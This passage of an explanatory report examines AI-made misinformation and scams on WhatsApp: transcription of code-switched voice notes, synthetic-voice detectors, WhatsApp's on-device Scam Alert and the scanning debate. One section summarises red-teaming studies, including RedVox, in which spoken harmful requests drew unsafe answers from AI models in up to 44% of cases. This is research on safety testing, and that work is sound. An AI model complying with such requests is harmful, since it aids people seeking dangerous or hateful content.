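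Annotators in the three countries also checked claims differently. The Indian annotator was a trained fact-checker who verified claims himself, the Indonesian was a student who relied largely on a government agency's list of hoaxes, and a Colombian annotator worked with a journalist from a fact-checking unit. Some of the difference between countries may come from these differences in method.

The subjects of the misinformation also varied by country. In India, 44% of it was anti-Muslim. Indonesian students received a lot of false health advice, including a story about a student who died after eating chocolate with instant noodles. In Colombia, politics was the most common subject.

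Much of this material was old. Fact-checkers had already debunked 60 of the 158 false items in India, 17 of 53 in Indonesia and 20 of 64 in Colombia. Group members almost never objected, with at most two corrections found among all 275 items.

### What newer data can add

Image and video generators have become much better since 2023, so Garimella's count is a historical baseline. There appears to be no comparable WhatsApp count for 2025 or 2026, in India or elsewhere.

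The largest Indian data donation since then covers the 2024 general election. Nemani and Garimella collected over 5.5 million messages from 4,818 groups, donated by 3,127 people in about 100 places in Uttar Pradesh. WhatsApp had marked 55,936 of the messages "forwarded many times". Forty local annotators labelled 16,379 messages for misleading claims, hate speech, religion, politics and other subjects, but did not label whether AI had made them.

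Someone could still add that label, though automating it would be risky. Current models had an F1 score of only 0.26 on misleading claims and 0.29 on hateful content in these messages, compared with 0.67 on political content. They also did better on viral messages than on ordinary ones, so a model that passed a test on viral messages might fail on ordinary ones. A model that read only text would miss most of the political messages, because about 65% of them were images or videos.

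*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) draws on a similarly large donation of about 5.2 million messages from 5,953 Indian groups. It estimates that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda spread more widely and through longer chains than normal messages, mainly as videos and images. Garimella found AI content in these same formats, so AI-made items might spread well too, but *Structural Dynamics* compares messages by how harmful they are, not by whether they were made with AI.

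Other recent figures come from fact-checkers. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports a 308% increase, which would be a fourfold rise, based on data from the fact-checking agency Lupa. Ferreira's *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (2026) describes a later Lupa survey of 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages. A rise as steep as 308% probably reflects a real increase in AI-made fakes, but it can't be used to estimate the share of WhatsApp messages that are AI-generated, for the same reason that a tipline's share can't.

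Studies of public platforms report higher shares of AI-generated content than Garimella does. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that 12.3% of the images in election posts on X were AI-generated, compared with about 1% of the texts. Drolsbach and Pröllochs's 5% is a share of misleading posts, whereas Garimella's "maybe 1%" is a share of everything his team saw. If 26% of viral items are misinformation, as in the Jharkhand village, and 1% are AI-made and misleading, AI accounts for nearly 4% of the misinformation (1 / 26). The gap between WhatsApp and X may therefore be much smaller than the reported figures suggest.

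A single annual figure can also hide sudden surges. BOOM found 45 cases of deepfakes targeting prominent Indians in 2025, many of them after India's military action against Pakistan in May. A sample of chats from that month could look very different from one collected in a quieter month.

### Were the fears overstated?

Garimella concludes that AI was not a major threat on WhatsApp, at least in volume and reach. Producing propaganda was never the main difficulty for the BJP, which already had people across the country making it and an established network for spreading it. A tool that makes propaganda easier to produce adds little if distribution limits the campaign. AI might help a new party without such a workforce more, but that party would still need groups to post in.

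The older evidence supports him, since people who wanted to mislead others on WhatsApp had plenty of material without AI. The public groups of 2019 contained a lot of misinformation before AI image generators were widely available, and the most common kind was an old photograph with a false caption. In Latin America, a rumour about escaped convicts abducting children has circulated since 2016.

This is a convincing account of mass political content in 2023. But Garimella also argues that AI is not a predominant tool for electoral influence in India. His data ended about six months before the 2024 general election began, and counting items doesn't measure their influence on voters. One fake recording of a candidate the day before a vote could do more damage than hundreds of AI-generated pictures of gods. A large rise in AI-generated content would likewise not prove a large rise in harm, since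 some of the items Garimella found were merely inspirational.

To measure effects, researchers have to change what people see. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports a deactivation experiment on WhatsApp in Brazil. In a deactivation experiment, some people cut back their use of an app, and researchers compare them with others who don't. This can show whether using WhatsApp changes what people believe, but isolating the effect of AI-made messages would require a different design. The evidence from X is mixed. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that AI-made misleading posts there were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, but slightly less believable.

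Counting viral items is also a poor way to detect the use of AI that Garimella considers most important, tailoring messages to particular audiences. Suppose a party has a chatbot write 1,000 versions of a message and posts each in a few groups. If no version is forwarded five times in a row, none gets the "forwarded many times" label, and the whole campaign is missing from the sample, even if it reaches more people than any item included.

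Fraud is even harder to find this way. A criminal who clones someone's voice to ask their mother for money doesn't need the message to be forwarded. It is sent in a one-to-one chat, and projects like the European one deliberately don't collect those. A low share of AI-made items among viral messages is therefore almost no evidence about how often this kind of fraud happens.

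## Voice notes, code-switched speech and synthetic audio

Deciding whether a voice note is harmful and deciding whether its voice is synthetic are separate tasks that need separate software, because a real person can record a threat and a cloned voice can read out a cooking recipe. Software that looks for harmful meaning usually works from a transcript. In an August 2026 test on African speech that mixes languages, even the best transcription system made more than one error for every three words. Synthetic-voice detectors don't need a transcript, but they often fail on languages, voice generators and recordings unlike those in their training data.

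### From recording to transcript

Speech recognition software first turns the recording into text, and a text classifier such as a guard model then labels the text safe or unsafe. The usual measure of the first step is the word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with one written by a person:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the person's transcript

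Suppose someone says "kal subah market closed rahega" (the market will be closed tomorrow morning) and the software transcribes it as "kal subha market rahega". It has misspelled one word and dropped another, so the word error rate is 2 / 5 = 40%. The word error rate counts both mistakes equally, even though the misspelling is harmless and dropping "closed" loses the fact that the market will be shut.

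Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriSwitch*, tested five systems on code-switched speech from YouTube videos and podcasts. These are some of the word error rates:

| System | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Yoruba | Luganda | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara V2.5 | 25% | 32% | 34% | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Omnilingual 7B | 52% | 39% | 39% | 70% | 85% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.6 | 45% | 45% | 36% | 77% | 96% | 55% |
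| ElevenLabs | 52% | 41% | 39% | 75% | 91% | 56% |
| Sahara V2 | 50% | 46% | 43% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

Sahara's lead needs independent confirmation because the researchers work for its maker, Intron Health. They also told every system the main language of each recording, which software checking real voice notes would usually have to infer. On the other hand, they counted a missing tone mark as an error. Missing marks can make a word ambiguous, as with the Yoruba *igba*, which can mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg", but a classifier might still recognise a threat from unmarked text.

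In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Okocha and Grant (2026) tested 11 speech recognition systems on 2,000 recordings that mix English and Yoruba. Almost all the systems got more than 97% of the Yoruba words wrong, though missing tone marks may explain part of this. They did far better on the English words, so a single error rate for the whole recording would hide how little Yoruba they recognised.

Transcription software can also omit English words from code-switched speech. In one Swahili recording about building work, Omnilingual left out the English phrase "plaster work" all three times and produced a fluent sentence without it. The omissions account for only about six of the 33 words, so they barely affect the system's overall error rate. If the missing words had been "bank PIN", the transcript of a scam might have looked like ordinary Swahili.

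### How errors in the two steps combine

Suppose 100 harmful voice notes each contain a key phrase, and without it they look harmless. The phrase survives transcription in 70 of them, and the classifier catches 80% of those:

recall = 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%

The classifier's own recall of 80% does not measure how well it detects the 30 notes that lost their key phrase. If the remaining words were enough to identify a fifth of those 30, the system would catch six more, and its recall would rise to 62%.

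A survival rate of 70% may be too high. At a word error rate of 36%, if errors fell on words independently, a three-word phrase would be transcribed correctly only about 26% of the time (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64). Real errors tend to cluster, and a classifier can often cope with a misspelled word, so the usable share should be higher than 26%. But the classifier's 80% may also be too high if its developers measured it on typed text without transcription errors. They would have to run the whole system on labelled recordings to find its recall.

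### Classifying the sound itself

Some systems detect abuse directly from audio, without a transcript. Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) tested this approach in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages*. They used ADIMA, a collection of 11,775 clips in ten Indian languages, labelled as abusive or not. They ran the clips through CLAP, a model that turns sounds into lists of numbers, and trained a small classifier on the results. Its F1 score averaged 76.6%. In the five languages where they could compare it with a fully supervised system, it scored 1 to 3 points lower.

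CLAP's training data paired sounds with English descriptions and included none of the ten languages. The classifier also did almost as well, on average, when its training included no labelled clips in the test language. It therefore probably relied more on tone and loudness than on words. That could be enough to catch shouted abuse, but a calm voice asking for a bank PIN would lack those cues. Sankaran and colleagues suggest that their approach reduces the need for labelled data, but they trained the classifier on all the labelled clips in ADIMA's training set.

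General-purpose models that accept audio may also have the problems of transcription. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared such models with systems that transcribe the speech and pass the text to the same underlying language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its transcribing counterpart. Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently, but the transcribing systems did better with background noise. The audio models retained information about how somebody was speaking but didn't use it.

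### When the harmful request is spoken

In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on harmful statements and requests that volunteers recorded in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The researchers sent the recordings with a short typed question, and also sent typed requests accompanied by silence or background noise. Across all these tests, 5.1% of the answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. Nearly a third of the requests concerned stereotypes, so not every unsafe answer helped with something dangerous.

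Spoken requests drew harmful or borderline answers most often, from 10% to 44% of the time depending on the model. Misheard words can't fully explain this, because most of the open models also gave worse answers to typed requests when they were accompanied by a recording with no speech.

Code-switching made a small difference when one of the languages was English. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) used synthetic voices in the same five languages and found average harmful-compliance rates of 16.4% for requests in one language, 17.0% for mixtures with English and 20.9% for mixtures without it.

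Neither test includes a low-resource language, and developers publish little that would fill the gap. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 38 releases of speech models and found that only three reported a safety test in any language besides English. Collecting real voices is also difficult. Only half of the 52 volunteers agreed to have their recordings released, and many feared that somebody would recognise their voice saying something harmful. That fear would be even more reasonable in a language with few speakers.

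### How a detector recognises a synthetic voice

An audio deepfake detector looks for traces that voice generators leave in the sound, such as unnatural detail at high frequencies. It turns the recording into numbers, either by measuring the energy at each frequency over time or by using an encoder pretrained on large amounts of speech. A classifier trained on real and synthetic recordings then scores the file, and the detector flags it if the score passes a threshold.

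Researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real recordings. Here is an invented example:

| Threshold | Fakes missed | Real recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 3% |

The equal error rate is 10%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a rate well above 50% means the detector tends to score real speech as more likely to be fake than fake speech.

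A detector can have a low equal error rate and still perform poorly at the threshold its developers chose. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested one detector on English recordings collected online. Its equal error rate was 7.25%, but at the threshold it used, it classified only 56% of the recordings correctly.

### Unfamiliar languages

Datasets of fake speech now cover many languages. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) lists MLAAD, with 51 languages and 140 generators, and IndicSynth, with 12 Indian languages but only three generators. SEA-Spoof covers South-East Asian languages, and *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) introduces a benchmark for the same region with fakes made by neural codecs. Detectors trained on other kinds of fakes often fail to recognise these.

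*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) notes that three older detectors had equal error rates from 8% to 93% on IndicSynth. The real speech in that comparison came from a separate collection, so differences in recording may have affected the scores. Neural Defend's own detector caught all but 17 of 741,594 fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. That test contained no real speech, so a program that labelled every clip fake would have scored higher.

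Borodin and colleagues tested 11 detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages, 45 of them low-resource by their definition. They set each detector's threshold on existing benchmarks and measured the share of fakes it caught in each language. One detector, Nes2Net, caught 99.8% of the fakes in Chechen and 0.01% in Catalan. Another, AASIST3, caught 99.9% in Danish and 0.2% in Welsh, even though the same program, Piper, had generated the fakes in both languages.

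Borodin and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that language itself matters. They may be right, but Piper uses a different default voice for each language, so changing from Danish to Welsh also changes the voice, and perhaps the quality of the recordings it was trained on.

They also report averages in which ten of the 11 detectors caught a slightly larger share of fakes in low-resource languages than across all 66 languages, although they write that several detectors did noticeably worse in the low-resource ones. Many of those languages had only one generator, which may have been easy to detect. This test had no real speech either. AASIST3's average catch rate of 90% is much less impressive given that it wrongly flagged about 41% of real recordings on the benchmarks used to set its threshold.

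*SpeechFake* (2025) provides better evidence that language matters, because its detectors were trained on audio from every generator. Trained only on English and Chinese, they did worse in other languages, particularly French and Hindi. An encoder pretrained on many languages removed much of the gap. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) similarly found that large pretrained models worked well across languages after fine-tuning on English alone, and concluded that the realism of the fake matters more than the language.

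### Unfamiliar generators and recordings

Detectors can fail just as badly when the language stays the same. In *XMAD-Bench* (2025), six detectors for Arabic had equal error rates of 0–5% on recordings like those in their training data. On Arabic recordings from other sources, the rates rose to 26–69%.

Li and colleagues collected real and fake speech by 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages. All 11 detectors they tested on these recordings had equal error rates of about 40–50%, close to guessing. One detector had achieved 0.15% on a standard laboratory benchmark. Retraining it on SpoofCeleb, one of eight training collections they compared, reduced its rate on the social media recordings from 49.4% to 27.65%, still far too high for a tool people would rely on.

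AASIST, an older detector, performed poorly even in English, with an equal error rate of 34%, compared with 52% in Chinese and 5% in Hungarian. Some languages had few recordings, so the Hungarian figure may be due to chance. But English has the most training data, so its 34% error rate suggests that new generators and social media processing cause much of the error.

### Fakes that mix languages

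*VietPrism* (Hoang and Le, 2026) is one of the few tests of code-switched fakes. Hoang and Le took about 404,000 clips of Vietnamese speech from YouTube, nearly half of which mix in English. They then used four generators to clone the speakers' voices reading the same sentences. All five detectors they tested had Vietnamese in their training data, but the results depended heavily on the generator. One detector made no errors on two of the generators but had an equal error rate of 56% on MiniMax, a commercial generator.

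MiniMax's fakes were also harder to detect when the speaker switched languages, with an equal error rate up to 7.1 points higher on one detector. The three open generators didn't show the same pattern. Hoang and Le suggest that commercial software makes smoother transitions between languages, but they tested only one commercial generator. The mixed clips average fewer than three English words each, so heavier mixing might have a larger effect.

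The real clips, unlike the synthetic ones, had also gone through YouTube's compression and noise-removal software. A detector could respond to traces of that processing instead of the voice. This might help explain some of the strangest results. For example, one detector had an equal error rate of 99.99% on one generator, meaning it scored almost every real clip as more likely to be fake than the synthetic ones.

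Arabic speakers often mix languages too. *Tell me Habibi, is it Real or Fake?* (2025) introduces a large set of fake videos in which speakers switch between Arabic and English or between Arabic dialects, and reports that the fakes are hard for both people and detectors to recognise.

### What messaging apps do to the evidence

Messaging apps compress audio by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, which may include the traces of synthesis that a detector needs. WhatsApp's voice notes use a format called Opus. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that Opus reduced detectors' accuracy even at 256 kilobits per second, a setting at which most people would hear no difference.

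Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured how compression affects a simple fake-speech detector that used 36 acoustic features. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the audio was compressed differently from its training data. The rate for a version using only the four features that best separated real speech from fake rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. This version lost less accuracy mainly because it was less accurate to begin with, and the two versions ended up almost equally accurate.

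Calls can also lose small pieces of sound in transmission. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* that compression and data loss together significantly weakened three deepfake detectors.

Developers can recover much of the accuracy by training for these conditions. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organisers applied random combinations of compression, noise, echo and other changes to more than 100,000 recordings. An unadapted detector had an equal error rate of 42.6%, compared with 5.10% for the best entry. About half of the real speech came from Common Voice, a public collection that many teams may have trained on, which could have made the task easier.

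Even a 5% error rate would be too high for scanning ordinary chats, because fakes are presumably rare there and so most of the flagged voice notes would be real. Such a detector would be more useful to a fact-checker who already has a reason to suspect a particular file.

Luong and colleagues warn that simulated processing may not match what real apps do. *RTCFake* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by playing speech through live connections on WeChat, Telegram, Zoom and other services and recording it at the other end. A live call still differs from a voice note that someone saves, converts, posts in another app and forwards again. Forwarding alone may degrade the audio little if the app passes on the same file, but playing the note aloud and recording it on a second phone adds the room's echo and another round of compression. None of these tests measures how detection accuracy changes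 as a voice note goes through several of these steps.

### Evidence from WITNESS

WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. The Force does similar work to India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, but internationally. About 30% of the cases it has analysed came from partners in Africa, 28% from Asia, 28% from Europe and 14% from Latin America.

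One case involved a leaked conversation between prominent Nigerian figures. The experts couldn't reach a firm conclusion with AI detection tools because the recording was low quality and heavily compressed, with music in the background. These are problems with the recording, so the case doesn't show that the speakers' language confused the tools. The force's cases also can't show how often detectors fail in general, because people are more likely to send it files they couldn't resolve themselves.

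*TRIED* (Anlen and Wojciak, 2025) sets out the organisation's framework for evaluating detection tools, which draws on these cases. The framework's first principle, as WITNESS (2025) summarises it, is to test tools on the compressed, noisy, edited and multilingual files that circulate on messaging apps and social media. People without technical training should also be able to interpret the results. For the Nigerian recording, a tool that reported "too compressed to judge" would have been more useful than one that gave a confident score.

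### Testing the difficulties together

The main detector tests each cover part of what WITNESS asks for:

| Test | Languages | Code-switching | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borodin and colleagues | 66, including 45 low-resource | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hoang and Le | Vietnamese | With English | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | 14, mostly widely spoken | Not reported | Real social media files |
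| Luong and colleagues | English, Mandarin, Japanese, Vietnamese | Not reported | Simulated |

None of these studies tests code-switched speech in a low-resource language after it has passed through a messaging app. Their separate results cannot simply be added up to predict how a detector would perform in that case, because the difficulties may interact. For example, suppose a detector can recognise a fake from either of two traces, and a change of language hides one while compression hides the other. The detector will do well when each change is tested alone but miss every compressed fake in the new language.

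## Detecting scams on the phone without breaking encryption

WhatsApp can't read an encrypted message, but the recipient's phone decrypts it before displaying it, so software on the phone can check it for signs of a scam. In August 2026, WhatsApp began testing Scam Alert, which warns users about likely scam messages without revealing their contents to the company. Meta has not said which languages Scam Alert works in or how many scams it catches.

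### How Scam Alert works

Some Android beta testers received Scam Alert in late August, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026). The feature is off by default. When a user turns it on, WhatsApp downloads a small model that checks incoming messages from people who are not in the user's contacts. According to a technical post by Meta, the model uses the wording and how the conversation develops to estimate whether a message fits a known pattern of fraud.

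If the model flags a message, the warning "This may be a scam" appears in the chat. The sender doesn't see it, so it shouldn't tip off a scammer, as Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026) points out. The recipient can block the sender, report the chat, keep talking or mark the chat as trusted. Marking it as trusted removes the warning and stops Scam Alert from flagging that chat again. The recipient can then send WhatsApp the last five messages received to help correct the model. WhatsApp gets no message content unless the recipient chooses to share it.

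Checking only messages from non-contacts leaves most personal conversations alone, but it can miss scams. If a criminal takes over a friend's account, Scam Alert won't check the messages because the friend is already a contact. It may also miss slow frauds. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes romance scams in which the criminal builds a long relationship before proposing a fake investment. By then the victim may have saved the number or marked the chat as trusted.

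### Stopping the company from targeting one person

A model that detects scams could be swapped for one that detects something else, such as plans for a protest. Meta designed its system to make it impossible to secretly swap the model on just one person's phone.

Before releasing a version, Meta computes a SHA-256 hash of each model file. Unlike the image hashes that tiplines use, a SHA-256 hash changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the file. Meta lists the hashes in a document, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs a hash of that document with a key that Meta doesn't hold. The signed hash then goes into a public log that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones.

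The phone requests the model through a relay that hides its internet address, so the server can't identify the user. The phone then checks Cloudflare's signature, the log entry and the hashes of the downloaded files, and refuses to load the model if any check fails. When Meta compares two versions, each phone picks its own test group at random, and both versions must be in the public log.

Users can also see which messages the model flagged and which version of it was running, but none of this shows how well it detects scams.

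### Training on reported scams

Meta trained the model on scam conversations that users had reported. This gives it real examples, including tactics the company might not have thought of. But the model learns most about the scams that people recognise and report, in the languages those people use.

A language may have few reports because it has few speakers on WhatsApp, because its speakers don't know how to report, or because they don't expect a report to help. The reports that arrive may also be hard to use. An older version of the *Bot FAQs* for ScamShield, a Singaporean anti-scam service, warns that reviewers will find non-English reports harder to understand and may be unable to decide whether the message was a scam. Meta may handle this better, but it would still need people or software that can read each language well enough to label the reports.

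How much the training carries over to a language with few reports depends on the model's pretraining, which Meta doesn't describe. The training is less likely to carry over to scams that rely on local details, such as the name of a mobile-money service.

Scammers' tools cover far more languages. For *Deceptive by Design* (2026), C4ADS worked with an Associated Press reporter to examine software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One tool, KT Smart Translation, combines four translation services based on large language models and covers over 100 languages. Another can manage conversations on 15 platforms and write automatic replies. The translations may be poor in some of these languages, but a scammer can try a new language far more easily than a developer can collect labelled scams in it.

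### What WhatsApp learns from the warnings

To learn whether the feature works, Meta collects counts of how many warnings appeared and how often people responded by trusting the sender or by blocking and reporting. The phone adds up its own counts, encrypts them and sends them through the relay to a protected area of a server, which is designed so that even Meta's engineers can't look inside. Software there merges the counts from many phones, discards any result based on too few people and adds random noise, so WhatsApp receives only the noisy totals.

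The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be the process that produces the totals. For every set of possible results *S*, the process has to satisfy

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. An observer who sees the total therefore learns almost nothing about whether that person received a scam.

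One standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε if each person can change the count by at most one. Here the average would be 10, which hardly matters in a count of 889 warnings but could make a count of 12 meaningless. Meta says that the app will show users the values of ε and δ it applies, and that phones will not send data if the protection is too weak.

### Why the counts don't reveal missed scams

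Suppose people receive 1,000 scams in each of two languages, and the same version of the model checks them all:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Scams flagged | 800 | 200 |
| False warnings | 89 | 22 |
| Total warnings | 889 | 222 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Scams missed | 200 | 800 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |

If everyone responds correctly to the warnings, people block or report 800 senders in language A and trust 89. In language B they block or report 200 and trust 22. In both languages about 90% of the responses confirm the warning, so the model looks equally good. The 800 missed scams in language B trigger no warning, so there are no responses to count.

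The smaller number of warnings in language B doesn't prove there is a problem either, because people may have received fewer scams in that language. If they received only 250 and the model caught 80% of them, it would still flag 200. With 22 false warnings, WhatsApp would receive the same counts. It can't tell the two cases apart because it can't see how many scams people received.

The difference could also grow. If half of the people who get a correct warning report the sender, WhatsApp gains 400 new examples in language A and only 100 in language B. Training on them would improve the model more in language A, where it already works better.

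The two counts can be used to estimate only the share of warnings that were wrong. Meta describes the user responses as essential for measuring the false-positive rate, but calculating that rate also requires the number of harmless messages the model checked, which the counts don't include.

Even that estimate depends on people responding correctly. Suppose 90 of 100 warnings are right, but 20 of the people facing a real scam believe the scammer and mark the chat as trusted. If the ten people who got false warnings also trust the sender, WhatsApp would see 30 trusted chats and estimate precision at 70%. The estimate can also be too high, because someone may block a harmless salesperson just to stop the messages, which makes a false warning look correct.

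WhatsApp could partly estimate recall by keeping some reported scams in each language out of the training data and running the model on them. This would show what share of reported scams the model catches, but not how well it does on scams that nobody recognised. Meta's technical post contains no recall or other accuracy figures and no list of languages, and Meta does not appear to have published either since.

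### How small languages could disappear

The rule against releasing results from too few people protects privacy, but it could also hide how the model performs in small languages. Meta says that if a group testing a new version is too small, the system withholds all of that group's results. It doesn't say whether it ever breaks the counts down by language, but if it does, the same rule would presumably apply.

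Suppose the minimum is 1,000 people and 50,000 speakers of a language have turned on Scam Alert. If 1% of them get a warning in a given period, only 500 people contribute to the count, and WhatsApp gets no result for that language. A model that misses most scams produces fewer warnings, which makes a result less likely. WhatsApp could wait longer or combine several languages, but combining them brings back the problem of averages. In the table, the two languages together have a precision of 90% and a recall of 50%, which describes neither language.

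### How outsiders could test it

Researchers who have the model don't need WhatsApp's counts. Meta says it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can verify that it checks only for scams. Before the beta, Meta gave the weights to experienced researchers through its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws. Researchers can use the public hashes to confirm that they have the same model as ordinary users.

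Researchers could use the weights to measure recall in each language. They would need scams labelled by native speakers, including romanised and code-switched ones, and realistic harmless messages from strangers, such as a courier asking for directions. Whole conversations would be better than single messages, because the model also uses the structure of the exchange. Researchers would then run the model at the threshold the app uses and count the errors.

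A test with only 200 scams per language would easily be enough to tell the two languages in the table apart, because a recall of 80% or 20% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. If recall were low, running the model at other thresholds would show whether its scores had merely shifted, as they sometimes do in guard models.

No one seems to have published a test of Scam Alert by language. Finding realistic messages for such a test would probably be harder than running it. Translated English scams would miss local tricks, and donated chats raise consent problems. Meta plans to let researchers in its bug bounty try their own inputs and look for systematic ways to evade the model, so a language in which the model fails badly might qualify.

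Publishing the weights also helps scammers, who can rewrite a message until the model stops flagging it. But any model that runs on people's phones is hard to keep secret from a determined criminal, so withholding the weights might hinder honest researchers more than scammers.

### Google's scam detection

Google offers several scam detectors for Android phones and says more about languages than Meta does:

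| Detector | What it checks | Default | Languages named |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's Scam Alert | Messages from non-contacts | Off | None |
| Google Messages | Text messages | On | English, Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, among others |
| Pixel chat notifications | Notifications from other chat apps | On | English only |
| Pixel calls | Possible scam calls | Off | Listed by country instead |

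The Google Messages scam detector started in the United States, Britain and Canada. Google expanded it to more than 20 countries on February 25, 2026, according to Jetstream's *Google Messages Scam Detection Expands to Over 20 Countries* (2026). All six languages Google names have plenty of training data.

The notification detector is the closest to Scam Alert because it can check messages from encrypted apps. Android Authority names WhatsApp and Signal among the apps the detector covers. The phone reads the notification after the app has decrypted the message, so Google doesn't need WhatsApp's cooperation. But the detector doesn't warn people while they are in the chat app, and Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone* lists English as the only supported language.

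Google's *Use Scam Detection* lists 12 countries where the feature is available for calls, including India, Japan and Mexico, but it may not support all the languages spoken there. When it reached India in November 2025, it worked only in English and only on Pixel 9 phones, according to Storyboard18's *Google rolls out on-device scam detection in India*. Pixels of all models made up less than 1% of the Indian market. The phone also beeps during a call to let the other person know it is being checked, which could tip off a scammer, unlike Scam Alert's silent warnings.

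Google Messages sends more data off the phone than Scam Alert does. Its wider spam protection checks messages on the phone, but it uploads any links to Google and may briefly process the text of unencrypted messages on Google's servers. Google can also block spam before delivery and suspend senders. Blocking can protect people who never look at a warning, but a false alarm could stop a genuine message from arriving. InfoQ's *Whatsapp Tests on Device ML for Scam Detection with Privacy Preserving Analytics* (2026) also finds that the two companies divide the work between phone and server differently.

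Google says Android's defences protect people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. This is a count of warnings and blocks, so, like WhatsApp's counts, it doesn't show how many scams got through or in which languages.

### Labels for AI-made content

WhatsApp is also introducing labels for AI-made content, but only in channels, which it can read. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (2026) reports that some Android beta testers received them at the end of August. A channel's administrator can add the label "AI content" to a post, where all followers can see it, but can't remove it.

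The label covers images, videos and other media made or edited with any AI tool, even for small changes such as retouching a holiday photo. Plain text seems to be exempt, according to Digital Trends' *WhatsApp is making it easier for channel admins to label AI-generated posts*. A false rumour written by a chatbot would therefore not need a label.

Some countries legally require administrators to disclose AI-generated media, and 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp channel admins will soon get the ability to flag AI-generated media* links the labelling feature to new EU transparency rules. The feature relies mainly on administrators' honesty. WhatsApp may also detect AI-made media and add the label itself, but how often and how accurately it does so is unclear. People spreading deepfakes have good reason to leave the label off, so the share of labelled posts would be a poor measure of how much AI-made content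 appears in channels, and it would not cover private groups.

### The dispute over scanning private messages

Scam Alert is a voluntary form of client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks content before encryption or after decryption. Governments have considered making some form of scanning compulsory, mainly to find child sexual abuse material.

Supporters point out that platforms can compare unencrypted images with hashes of known abuse images and report any matches, but end-to-end encryption prevents their servers from doing this. User reports are a poor substitute, because people who trade such images won't report each other, and a child may be too frightened to report an abuser. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that phones could scan safely in many situations.

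Fraud is another argument for letting companies read messages. Storyboard18 reports that India lost more than ₹70 billion to digital fraud in the first five months of 2025. Victims often report a scam only after they have paid. A company that could read the first few messages might close the scammer's account before it reached thousands of other people.

Security researchers object that compulsory scanning would give governments and criminals a new way into every phone. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and colleagues argue that a system built to find abuse images could later search for other material, and that serious criminals would learn to evade it. Civil-liberties groups add that scanning would search everyone's messages without grounds for suspicion. People who depend on private messaging, such as journalists' sources, might stop using it even if nobody misused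 the scanning system.

Apple's experience supports some of these objections. In 2021 it announced a plan to compare hashes of photos on iPhones with hashes of known abuse images before uploading the photos to its cloud service. Researchers soon found ways to make different pictures produce the same hash, which could have led to false matches. Apple had planned further checks to catch such errors, but it dropped the system in 2022.

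Error rates matter much more when a detector reports people to the authorities. If a service carries 10 billion harmless messages a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.01% of them would raise a million false alarms daily. People who write in romanised text might be wrongly reported more often, because a detector can raise far more false alarms on such text, as Llama Guard did in Bangla. This problem affects detectors that look for grooming in text, but not those that match known images, since image matching doesn't depend on language.

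### The law in the UK and EU

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. This power doesn't cover fraud. In September 2023, a minister told Parliament that Ofcom would use it only where the technology was technically feasible. The power remains in law, but the government has not shown that any technology can meet this condition in an encrypted app.

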